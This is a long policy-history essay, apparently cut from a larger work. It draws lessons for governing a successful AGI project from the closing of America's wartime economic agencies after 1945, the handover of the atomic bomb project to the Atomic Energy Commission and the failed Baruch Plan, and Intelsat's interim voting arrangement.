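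The model weights would still exist after a vote to let the powers lapse, and the project's monopoly might survive too. *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can go on affecting behaviour after it expires. If a legal monopoly had kept an AGI project's rivals out for five years, they would need time to find staff and chips once it ended, and the project might stay ahead of them permanently.

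A clause for an AGI project would therefore have to say who receives the weights, who may run the AI and what happens to copies. It would also help to make continued operation physically difficult. For example, the chips could stop working unless several governments sent a new authorisation every month, so that the hardware, like the legal powers, would stop by default. The project might still bypass this lock or build chips without it. The governments would need to install the locks before the project succeeded and test them while they could still fix any faults.

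## How the wartime economic agencies were closed after 1945

During the Second World War, officials in Washington decided what American factories could make, what shops could charge and how much sugar a household could buy. By the middle of 1947 they had given up nearly all of these powers. Large, well-funded agencies closed, and the reasons help to show whether a successful AGI project would do the same.

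### What the agencies could order

President Franklin Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942. It could make firms fill military orders first, divide steel, copper and aluminium among factories, and ban the manufacture of nonessential goods. Carmakers stopped building civilian cars that February. At its peak, the board employed more than 20,000 people, including hundreds of executives whom the government paid a dollar a year while their companies paid their salaries.

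The Office of Price Administration (OPA) set maximum prices for most consumer goods, capped rents in many cities and rationed petrol, tyres, meat, sugar and shoes. It had about 60,000 paid staff, and volunteers ran most of its roughly 5,500 local boards. The Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion had authority over both agencies. Its staff was small, but its director could settle disputes between agencies, give them orders and plan the return to civilian production.

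Much of this structure was based on the *First War Powers Act* (1941), which let the president move functions between executive agencies. He could use this power only for the conduct of the war, and not on the General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending. The power would end six months after the war, or sooner if the president or both houses of Congress chose. The older departments would then automatically regain the functions they had lost, so nobody had to design a successor. Price control and the allocation of materials were authorized by separate laws with their own expiry dates.

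### The closures of 1945 to 1947

The War Production Board lifted more than 200 of its orders within about a week of Japan's surrender. President Harry Truman's order of 4 October 1945 (published by the Truman Library as *Creating the Civilian Production Administration and Terminating the War Production Board*) abolished the board from 3 November and gave its powers, staff, records and money to a new Civilian Production Administration.

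Little changed at first except the name and the leadership, but the new body had different instructions. It had to use its powers to return industry to peacetime production without government controls, and to "take all appropriate steps looking toward the liquidation of the Administration". Its head could also end many of its functions on his own authority.

Price control ended less smoothly. The law was due to expire on 30 June 1946, and Congress sent Truman an extension so weak that he vetoed it. Controls lapsed, and consumer prices rose by almost 6% in July. On 25 July Truman signed a new bill that revived price control for a year. When officials put ceilings back on meat prices, farmers kept their cattle off the market and butchers ran out of meat. Truman freed meat prices in October. The Republicans won both houses of Congress in November, and four days after the election Truman ended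 price controls on almost everything except rent, sugar and rice.

That left several agencies with little to do. On 12 December 1946, Truman merged four of them into an Office of Temporary Controls under *Executive Order 9809* (Truman Library): the Office of Price Administration (OPA), the Civilian Production Administration, the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, and the Office of Economic Stabilization. He had already abolished the Office of Economic Stabilization once, under *Executive Order 9620* (Truman, 1945), but revived it five months later when inflation became a worry. Time magazine gave a figure of 34,736 for what remained of OPA, evidently its staff.

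In an appropriation act of March 1947, Congress declared that the Office of Temporary Controls should close by 30 June. Truman closed it on 1 June. *Executive Order 9841* (1947), also from the Truman Library, transferred rent control to the Housing Expediter, rice price control to the agriculture secretary, subsidy claims to a government lending corporation and most of the remaining work to the commerce secretary.

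The six-month limit in the First War Powers Act played no part in these closures, because the United States was still legally at war. In April 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Fleming v. Mohawk Wrecking & Lumber Co* that war powers do not end when the fighting does. It upheld the merger and let the new office continue OPA's lawsuits. The state of war with Germany ended in October 1951 and the one with Japan in April 1952. If nothing else had forced the agencies to close, the president could have kept his reorganised government for years after the victory under that limit.

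### Two offices with opposite wishes

The Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies to develop radar, the proximity fuse, mass-produced penicillin and much else. In 1944 its head, the engineer Vannevar Bush, began planning to close it. He regarded it as a wartime body, expected its scientists to return to their universities, and wanted a permanent civilian foundation to support research in peacetime.

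Truman formally ended the Office of Scientific Research and Development on 31 December 1947. Because universities and companies did most of its research under contract, closing it largely meant finishing those contracts or finding new sponsors for them. The Navy became the sponsor of one large laboratory, and the Public Health Service took over medical contracts that helped start today's system of federal medical grants. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950.

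The Office of Strategic Services carried out espionage and sabotage abroad and had about 13,000 people at its peak. Its head, William Donovan, proposed a permanent peacetime intelligence service before the war ended, but Truman abolished the office with effect from 1 October 1945. The State Department got the research analysts, and the War Department got the spies and counter-intelligence officers, whom it kept together as a separate unit. In 1946 that unit became part of the Central Intelligence Group, which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) replaced in 1947.

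Both offices closed, even though Donovan opposed closing his. Bush supported closing his own, which made the process orderly. Many of Donovan's people kept their jobs and methods, and the work of both offices continued wherever another part of government wanted it.

### Why the controls ended

The war's clear end weakened the case for emergency controls much more in America, where factories and farms could soon meet civilian demand, than in Britain. Britain kept rationing until July 1954, and in 1946 it even began to ration bread, which it had never done during the war. It was short of food and of the dollars to import it, and its Labour government favoured economic planning. Parliament extended the main wartime supply powers for five years in December 1945 and then kept renewing them.

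Temporary staff also made closure easier. The executives at the War Production Board had jobs waiting for them, and their companies wanted to sell to consumers again. Bush's scientists were in a similar position. But this doesn't explain why OPA closed, since its leaders fought hard to keep price control.

Business lobbied against OPA, and the National Association of Manufacturers spent about $3 million on a campaign against price control in 1946. Polls early that year still showed large majorities in favour of keeping price ceilings. The meat shortage then gave people a reason to blame the controls, and Truman ended most of them within days of his party's defeat in the midterm elections. In Britain, the Conservatives campaigned against controls, won the 1951 election and ended the last food rationing three years later.

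Congress's power over laws and money best explains when the agencies closed. The Office of Price Administration (OPA) could not continue past June 1946 without a new law, and the Office of Temporary Controls could not continue without funding from Congress. But Congress had the same power throughout the war and kept renewing the controls. Shortages, business pressure and the election later gave opponents enough votes to use expiry dates and budgets to end the agencies.

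### Did the government shrink all the way back?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that government works like a ratchet. It grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would have been if its earlier growth had simply continued. Higgs is concerned less with government's spending than with its authority. In his account, each crisis leaves behind laws, court rulings and a public more used to intervention, which make the next expansion easier.

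Federal budget and employment records show both the fall and what remained.

| Fiscal year | Federal spending | Share of the economy | Civilian employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | $9.5 billion | about 10% | 1.0 million |
| 1945 | $92.7 billion | about 41% | 3.8 million |
| 1948 | $29.8 billion | about 11% | 2.1 million |

Government spending fell by two thirds in three years and almost returned to its pre-war share of the economy. But after adjusting for a price rise of about 70%, it was still roughly 80% higher than in 1940, and the government's civilian workforce was still twice as large.

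The tax system fits Higgs's thesis better than spending does. The number of Americans paying income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945. Employers began deducting the tax from wages in 1943 and still do. Rent control also lasted. New York State took it over from the federal government in 1950, and it still covers some apartments in New York City.

Critics object that spending can stay high for reasons other than a ratchet. In 1948 more than a third of the federal budget went to veterans' benefits and interest on the debt, both costs of the last war. The growing conflict with the Soviet Union accounted for some of the rest. The economist Randall Holcombe (1993) used the spending record to question whether ratchets explain the growth of the federal government. Higgs's appeal to public attitudes is also hard to test, because nobody knows what Americans would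 have accepted without the war.

After 1945, the government gave up almost all direct control of production and prices, but it kept the means of raising money and the knowledge of how to take control again. This supports a weaker claim than "never shrinks back fully".

### Counting the agencies that survive

Two studies of how often US government bodies end reached very different results. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that of 175 organisations that existed inside federal departments in 1923, 148 (85%) still existed in 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62% of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997.

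Most of the gap between Kaufman and Lewis comes from how they chose their samples. Kaufman started with organisations that had already lasted until 1923 and that belonged to cabinet departments, which tend to be stable. His sample therefore excluded any body created after 1923 and closed before 1973, including every wartime agency described here. Lewis followed new agencies from the start, including independent ones, so his sample included many that closed early. But it began in 1946, too late for all of the wartime agencies except the Office of Temporary Controls.

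Counting agencies requires deciding when each one ended. The War Production Board lost its name and leaders in November 1945, but the work its staff did continued until 1947. Parts of an agency can outlive the whole for much longer. ibiblio's *The War Agencies of the Executive Branch of the Federal Government* records that the Civil Air Patrol moved from the Office of Civilian Defense to the War Department in 1943. Truman closed that office in June 1945, but the patrol still exists as an auxiliary of the US Air Force.

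A new AGI project would be more like the young agencies in Lewis's sample than Kaufman's old bureaus. Lewis also found that agencies are more likely to end after political opponents of their creators take power, which matches what happened to price control in 1946. But his 62% figure is a poor forecast for an AGI project, because none of the agencies he counted could have resisted a government that wanted to close it.

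### The powers return

In September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which restored much of the wartime agencies' power. The president could again put military orders first, requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labour disputes and restrict consumer credit.

According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let most of these powers expire in 1953. It kept the powers to give government contracts priority and to finance production, and it has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950. The Act has lapsed at least twice in recent decades, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. Contracts signed before a lapse stay in force, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A few of the Act's provisions never expire.

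Oversight of the Defense Production Act did not last as well as the powers it grants. Levin (2025) told Congress that the joint committee it had set up to oversee the Act stopped operating in 1977. Presidents have since put the Act to new uses, including vaccines, baby formula and clean energy. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that it has become a general-purpose tool for subsidising favoured industries. In October 2026 President Trump invoked it to spend $150 million on increasing petrol and diesel production, although experts told CBS News that this would do little to lower prices (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*).

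The sums involved are growing. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Defense Production Act since the 2020 fiscal year, most of it for the pandemic. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone.

In late 2026 the Act was running on short extensions. It was due to expire on 30 September, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to 11 December. On 2 September Trump signed a stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December and extends a broad range of programmes, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). By 30 November Congress had not passed another stopgap, as Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown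 looms*.

A House committee has voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act until September 2031. The bill would let the president give government contracts priority only in a declared emergency or disaster. It would also remove the rule that Congress must pass a law to approve the Act's largest purchases and subsidies. Legislators of both parties apparently disagree more about the details than about whether the Act should continue.

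Emergency powers seem to last when few people notice the burden they impose and some organised group benefits from them. Price controls affected every shopper and every firm, and they ended in 1946, in 1953 and again in 1974, after President Nixon had revived them under another law. The power to put government contracts first survived. It inconveniences a limited number of companies and gives the military something it wants. The power to finance production also survived, and its recipients are grateful for the support.

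### Which of these causes an AGI project would share

An AGI project would lack the most important cause of these closures. Victory made the War Production Board less useful, because the country no longer needed so many tanks and bombers, but success would make an AGI project far more useful. The project's leaders could also argue that the danger had only begun, and there would be no clear event, such as a surrender, to show that it had ended.

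Pressure from business and voters might be weaker too. Companies that the project had shut out of the market would have good reason to lobby against it, as manufacturers did against OPA. But many other firms might depend on its AI, and ordinary people might know the project mainly for its cheap, useful services. Its powers would then resemble the parts of the Defense Production Act that Congress keeps renewing. Public pressure would grow if the project's AI put many people out of work and they blamed the project.

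Wartime agencies closed partly because Congress controlled their budgets, and it could control an AGI project's budget too, at least at first. Congress could fund the project through annual appropriations and require it to pay all its revenue into the Treasury. A project that kept its revenue could survive a vote like the one in March 1947.

Governments could also borrow staff, as the wartime agencies did, by recruiting researchers on fixed terms from companies and universities that agreed to keep their jobs open. Fewer careers would then depend on the project continuing. This would help less as AI took over the research. OPA's experience also suggests that closure depends more on outside pressure than on what the staff want.

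The largest practical difference between these agencies and an AGI project is what each would own when it closed. The War Production Board gave orders to factories it didn't own, so when it withdrew an order, the owner could go back to making cars. Bush's office likewise left most of its laboratories with universities and firms. An AGI project could also contract out some of its research, but somebody would still have to hold the model weights. The Office of Strategic Services is the closer precedent for the weights, because when Truman abolished it, the War Department kept the part it considered valuable.

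## Who received the atomic bomb project: civilian and international control, 1945–1947

The Manhattan Project is probably the closest precedent for a single AGI project that succeeds. This secret US Army programme built the first atomic bombs, and when the United States dropped two of them on Japan in August 1945, no other country could make one. On 1 January 1947 the Army handed the bombs, the plants and the secrets to a new civilian agency. The United States also offered to transfer them to an international authority, but the talks failed. The United States broke a promise to keep sharing its atomic knowledge with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

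### The scientists' campaign against the Army

The War Department had drafted a peacetime law on atomic energy by the end of the war. Its lawyers proposed a powerful commission that could include serving military officers. On 3 October 1945 President Truman called for quick passage of the resulting May–Johnson bill. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the project's leaders mostly supported the bill. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, told the House of Representatives that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the bomb, accepted the bill with some misgivings. But many scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories complained about it.

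The scientists feared that military officers would go on deciding what they could study and whom they could tell. Scientists at the four main sites agreed to send representatives to Washington to brief senators three times a week, according to the American Physical Society, and Truman dropped the bill before the end of November. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, which put civilians in charge and encouraged scientists to share information.

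Congress kept the first aim and weakened the second. After the public learned in February 1946 that a spy ring in Canada had passed atomic information to the Soviet Union, senators tightened the secrecy rules and gave the armed forces a formal channel of influence. Truman signed the bill, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, on 1 August.

The scientists had unusual leverage because the public admired them and the government needed some of them to stay.

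### What changed hands

The Act required the president to transfer to the new Atomic Energy Commission all atomic weapons and their parts, plants, technical information and fissionable material, meaning the plutonium and enriched uranium that can fuel a bomb. It also made the commission the only lawful owner of such material in the United States, and of any plant able to make enough of it for a bomb. The commission therefore took over the Army's entire monopoly, with legal protection from domestic rivals.

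The five commissioners first met on 13 November 1946, and the Army kept the project running for another seven weeks while they prepared to take over. *Report to the Congress by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Lilienthal, Bacher and colleagues, 1947) lists what they received at midnight on 31 December. The main sites were Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium; Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium; and Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed weapons. The project employed more than 5,000 people directly, and its contractors employed more than 50,000. The commission also received $501 million of the War Department's money, of which $264 million was already committed to contracts and other obligations.

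Daily work hardly changed. Companies such as General Electric went on operating the plants under contract, and the University of California went on running Los Alamos. The commissioners told the transferred staff to do their jobs as before and kept the Army's security rules in force. They appointed Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer in charge of the project's sites, as their acting deputy general manager and took on Groves as a consultant.

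The War Department accepted the deadline, and Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, urged the commissioners to take over as early as possible. The Army depended on Congress for its money, and atomic bombs would not have helped it defy Congress. It could also expect to receive the bombs in a war, whoever made them.

The armed forces kept several kinds of influence:

- The commission had to keep a Military Liaison Committee of officers fully informed about anything related to weapons. If the committee objected to a decision, the secretary of war or of the navy could ask the president to overrule the commission.
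- An officer had to head the commission's Division of Military Application.
- The president could order the commission to deliver bombs to the armed forces, or let them make their own.
- A new joint military organisation, initially under Groves, trained the crews who would assemble and handle the weapons.

Truman kept nearly all the nuclear parts of the weapons in civilian hands. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the armed forces had custody of almost every weapon but still needed the president's authority to use one, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* from The President and the Bomb.

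### More bombs under civilian control

The commission inherited a neglected arsenal. Many weapons experts had left Los Alamos, and the Hanford reactors were deteriorating. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, warned Truman that the country had no assembled bombs ready to use. The commission then repaired the reactors and built new ones. According to figures the Defense Department later declassified, the American stockpile grew from 9 weapons in 1946 to 13 in 1947, 170 in 1949, 299 in 1950 and 18,638 in 1960.

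Under the Act, this growth would have stopped if a president had done nothing, because the commission could make bombs only with his express consent, given at least once a year. But the president wanted the bombs, so the rule was as weak a restraint as the requirement to renew national emergencies every year.

Civilian advice was not a firm limit either. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the weapon to go ahead.

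The Act also expanded secrecy by creating a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making atomic weapons or fissionable material unless the commission chose to release them. This included ideas that a physicist developed alone. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it. The commission could not normally hire anyone until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had checked the person's character, associations and loyalty. In 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance.

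The 1946 Act gave civilians control of the atomic bomb project but hardly attempted to limit what anyone could order it to do. It divided authority a little, since the Senate had to confirm the commissioners and a joint committee of Congress had a right to full information. But the committee's members often pressed for more weapons. Closing the commission didn't reduce the arsenal either, since its weapons work passed to another civilian agency when Congress split up its functions in 1974.

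Like the atomic bomb project, an AGI project could move from generals to an elected government and become more powerful every year afterwards. Partners who want to reduce that power, whoever holds it, need a separate rule, such as a cap on computing power or a ban on certain uses, and someone outside the government to enforce it.

### A plan for international ownership

While Congress debated the domestic law, American officials were working on a larger transfer, of atomic energy to international control. The United States, Britain and Canada had called for this in November 1945, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up its own atomic energy commission to design it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the American preparations and appointed five consultants under Lilienthal. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues,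 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

Acheson's committee saw little hope in a treaty that merely outlawed atomic weapons and relied on inspectors. The same enriched uranium can serve a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with it. The committee's consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run everything dangerous, including uranium supplies, the plants that made bomb material and research on explosives. Governments and companies could still do less dangerous work, such as using small research reactors. Any dangerous plant in national hands would then be a violation, so inspectors would not need to establish its purpose.

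The authority would spread its plants and stocks around the world. If a country seized the plants on its own soil, it would reveal its intentions, and other countries would have their own plants to respond with. Forethought's plan to divide an AGI project's data centres between countries follows the same logic.

The transfer would happen in stages, first raw materials, then production plants and finally explosives. The United States would release its knowledge in the same order. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to a year in a five-year effort to build a bomb. The plan let the United States keep making bombs for some time. It also left the existing American plants in place during the transition, so the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down.

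Barnard and colleagues expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway, so giving it up meant losing less. They left the timetable to diplomats because they thought it would affect whether countries accepted the system but not whether it worked. The timetable became one of the main obstacles to acceptance.

### Which side would disarm first

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American offer. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the idea of an international authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers could veto such punishment, and Baruch wanted them to give up the veto in atomic cases. He argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop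 making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working and the punishments were in place.

Time reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson thought it would almost certainly make the Soviet Union reject the plan. The clause also added little protection, since punishing a great power might mean a world war whatever the Charter allowed.

On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a ban on atomic weapons, destroy all existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from the time. In July he told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that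 sanctions under the Soviet proposal would go through the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet position softened in the autumn. According to David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then said that no veto would obstruct the inspectors' daily work. But the Soviet Union still wanted the ban to come before international control, and it would not give up its veto over punishing violations.

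The following comparison shows what each country would have given up at each stage, and its position if the other had then stopped cooperating.

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| American plan: raw materials | Gives up control of its uranium and some theoretical secrets. If the Soviet Union stops, it may build a bomb up to a year sooner. | Gives up control of its uranium and admits foreign surveyors. If the United States stops, it still has its bombs and knows more about possible targets. |
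| American plan: production plants | Gives up its plants and the knowledge of how to run them. If the Soviet Union stops, it may seize a plant on its soil and make a bomb within a year. | Gives up its own bomb programme. If the United States stops, it has the only bombs. |
| American plan: weapons | Gives up its bombs. If the Soviet Union has a hidden programme, it may become the only armed power. | Has nothing more to give up. If the United States has hidden some bombs, the Soviet Union has none. |
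| Soviet plan: ban and destruction | Gives up its bombs within three months. If the Soviet Union stops, it can build bombs without inspection. | Gives up the right to build bombs. If the United States cheats, the Soviet Union has lost little, especially if it has continued in secret. |
| Soviet plan: inspection | Opens its plants. If the Soviet Union stops, the United States has to start making bombs again. | Opens its plants. If the United States stops, it knows where those plants are and can rearm faster. |

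Under the American order of steps, the United States would stay armed until the end and the Soviet Union would have to trust it in the meantime, while the Soviet order required the United States to disarm before it could check whether anyone else was arming.

Smaller steps might have reduced the risk. The United States could have placed three of its nine bombs under joint guard each time the Soviet Union opened a group of sites. *The Manhattan Project* describes the American offer as a series of reductions, each following a stage of control, but Baruch promised to dispose of the bombs only when the whole system worked. Even small steps would have been harder for the Soviet Union to reverse, because the United States could have rebuilt a bomb and would still have known where the Soviet uranium mines were. The size of the American stockpile was also secret, so Soviet inspectors would have had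 trouble confirming that the last bomb had gone.

### Could the offer have succeeded?

At the end of December 1946 the UN commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further. Token debate continued into 1948, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

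Molotov called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly, and some later historians have largely agreed with him. The United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll within six weeks of Baruch's speech. Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control. But the consultants, at least, seem to have made their proposal sincerely, and Truman could have wanted international control and still refused to disarm first.

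The evidence about Stalin is stronger. He began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and continued it throughout the talks. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The recollection is late, but it fits what both governments did. In 1974 the historian Barton Bernstein argued that neither country was willing to take the risks the other's terms required.

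Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. If so, a softer veto clause would not have saved the plan. They also warn against drawing too much from a single case, because one large shock might have changed the outcome. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Later history partly supports this. Governments have accepted the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects civilian nuclear plants without owning them. But the agency did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to give up any bombs.

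*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. In 1946 the United States had no substitute for the bomb, which it relied on to offset the large Soviet army in Europe.

An earlier approach to the Soviet Union might have had better prospects. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt of an arms race and urged them to approach the Soviets while the project's success was still uncertain. They refused, so nobody knows whether Stalin would have bargained more seriously then.

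### The promise to Britain

In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Churchill and Roosevelt recorded their refusal in an aide-mémoire, a short diplomatic note. It also promised Britain full collaboration on atomic energy, for military and commercial purposes, after the defeat of Japan. The collaboration would end only if both governments agreed.

Britain had earned this promise by starting serious work on a bomb before the United States did and later sending many of its best scientists to the Manhattan Project. By the end of the war, the Americans already had most of what Britain could contribute.

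The Act of 1946 ended most of the collaboration. It barred the commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government. It also banned the exchange of information about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and its secrecy rules stopped the exchange of weapons data. A later treaty, or a later agreement that Congress approved, could override these provisions. The Hyde Park promise could not, because it was older than the Act and Congress had never approved it.

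Few people in Washington knew about it. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and his copy of the note was lost in the files of his naval aide, apparently because someone thought "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb, referred to ships. Congress passed the Act without knowing of the promise. In 1952 McMahon told Churchill that he would have written the law differently if he had known of Britain's wartime agreements with the United States.

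Truman could not claim ignorance of the promise to Britain. Britain had supplied a copy of the note, and in November 1945 he himself signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation" with the British and Canadian prime ministers. In April 1946 he told Clement Attlee, Britain's prime minister, that this did not oblige the United States to help Britain build an atomic plant. Vetoing the Act would have endangered civilian control for the sake of a secret promise to foreigners. Britain could do little to retaliate because it was waiting for Congress to approve a large American loan.

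Britain had some leverage because it had a share of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it gave the United States that share for two years, and gave up a wartime right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb. In return it received information in a few limited fields. Britain had meanwhile decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952.

Congress relaxed the rules slightly in 1954 and allowed close cooperation on weapons in 1958. By then Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, which made the Americans keener to pool research with their allies. Britain had waited 12 years, and it regained its place mainly by becoming useful again. A country that contributes chips or researchers to an AGI project might not get a second chance as Britain did, so it could insist on a public treaty that the legislature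 has approved, and could keep back something the project will still need after it succeeds.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

People who work on AI often cite nuclear institutions as models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants.

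Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between nuclear technology and AI. Governments controlled and paid for early nuclear work, whereas private companies lead in AI and sell it throughout the economy. A transfer like the one in 1947 would take a valuable business away from its owners, who could fight it in court and in Congress. Nuclear work also depended on scarce uranium and enormous special-purpose plants. Large data centres are visible too, but many do ordinary commercial work, and inspecting them would disrupt far more of the economy.

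The dangers of the bomb were also obvious after Hiroshima, whereas an AGI project might succeed without any comparable disaster.

The leader in AI could also have more to lose from sharing control than a country with nuclear weapons. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to its owner's power.

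Another difference is that an AGI project could deliver its model weights and secretly keep a perfect copy, whereas the Army no longer had a bomb after delivering it to the commission. An AGI handover would therefore have to include the computers needed to run the weights, and inspections to find any other computers that could run them.

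## Interim agreements: Intelsat and the AGI treaties modelled on it

The United States would not give up the atomic bomb in 1946, but it later gave up control of satellite communications, another technology in which it led. In 1964 it founded the satellite organisation Intelsat with its allies, on terms that let it make most decisions alone. Those terms were an interim arrangement, a governance agreement that its parties must renegotiate by a set time. The new terms took effect in 1973 and ended the American majority. Forethought's plan for an international AGI project borrows both Intelsat's voting system and the duty to renegotiate.

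### How the United States controlled Intelsat

In August 1962 Congress passed a law to create COMSAT, a private company that would build a global satellite system with other countries. Nobody had worked out how those countries would take part. William Carter, who handled the question at the State Department, recalled in Seavey's *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (1985) that "there really was no plan at all". The government wanted to move quickly because it was ahead of the Soviet Union in this part of the space race. Carter opposed a body with one vote per country because he thought it would become a debating society.

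COMSAT dominated the negotiations that followed, according to *International Satellite Communications and the Law*. Under the interim agreement of August 1964, each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which depended on how much it expected to use the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the American share at 60.1% initially and never less than 50.5%, because later members could hold at most 17% between them. These figures are slightly inconsistent. If later members took the full 17%, each founder would keep 83% of its original share, which would leave the United States with 49.9%. A starting share of about 61% would give the 50.5% minimum.

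COMSAT cast the American votes, so it could carry any ordinary decision alone. But for 14 kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required votes exceeding the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so COMSAT also needed some European votes. If members still disagreed after 60 days about certain budgets, contracts, launches or satellites, the required margin fell to 8.5 points, and COMSAT could go ahead without Europe if it had those three countries' support. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

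### Renegotiation, three years late

The Europeans accepted American control partly because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later, when their own technology had improved. The Americans expected this too, and tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

The treaty required Intelsat's governing committee to report on permanent terms by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to convene a conference, and members were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970. The permanent terms had to protect existing investments and give every member a chance to influence general policy. They did not have to end the American majority, and the committee could recommend making the interim terms permanent. The interim terms would stay in force until new ones replaced them.

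American officials had prepared a paper on the permanent terms by October 1967, and it appears in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*. The talks opened in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, who later led the American delegation and chaired the negotiations, describes the talks in Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). They took 27 months, although Leonard Marks, the delegation's first chairman, had hoped to finish in one conference and President Nixon expected a deal by the end of 1969. Japan and Australia proposed the main compromise in 1970, and the members agreed on a text in May 1971.

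The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) required two thirds of the members, holding two thirds of the investment shares, to join before the new treaty could take effect. The United States held more than half the shares, so it could have kept its majority by refusing to sign. It signed, and the treaty took effect on 12 February 1973.

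Under the new treaty, no member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. A major decision needed either two thirds of the votes, cast by at least four members, or the support of all but three members, whatever their share of the votes. The United States could block a two-thirds majority on its own, but the other members could still outvote it unless at least three of them sided with it.

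COMSAT gave up management more gradually. It kept running the satellites under contract for up to six years, while Intelsat built up its own staff, and handed over in 1979. Intelsat then had to contract out as much technical work as was practicable, so COMSAT could hope for more business.

The settlement was weakest on rival systems. The United States had wanted a single global network, but Europe wanted the freedom to launch regional satellites. Under the compromise, any member planning a separate system had to let Intelsat assess the economic harm, but Intelsat's findings were not binding. By 1985 American regulators had approved private competitors to Intelsat, and Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead with them whatever Intelsat concluded.

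Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables weakened Intelsat, and the end of the Cold War removed much of America's political interest in it. In 2001 its members turned it into a private company. The amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* includes a "Lifeline Connectivity Obligation", intended to protect service to countries that depended on the network.

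### Why Washington kept its word

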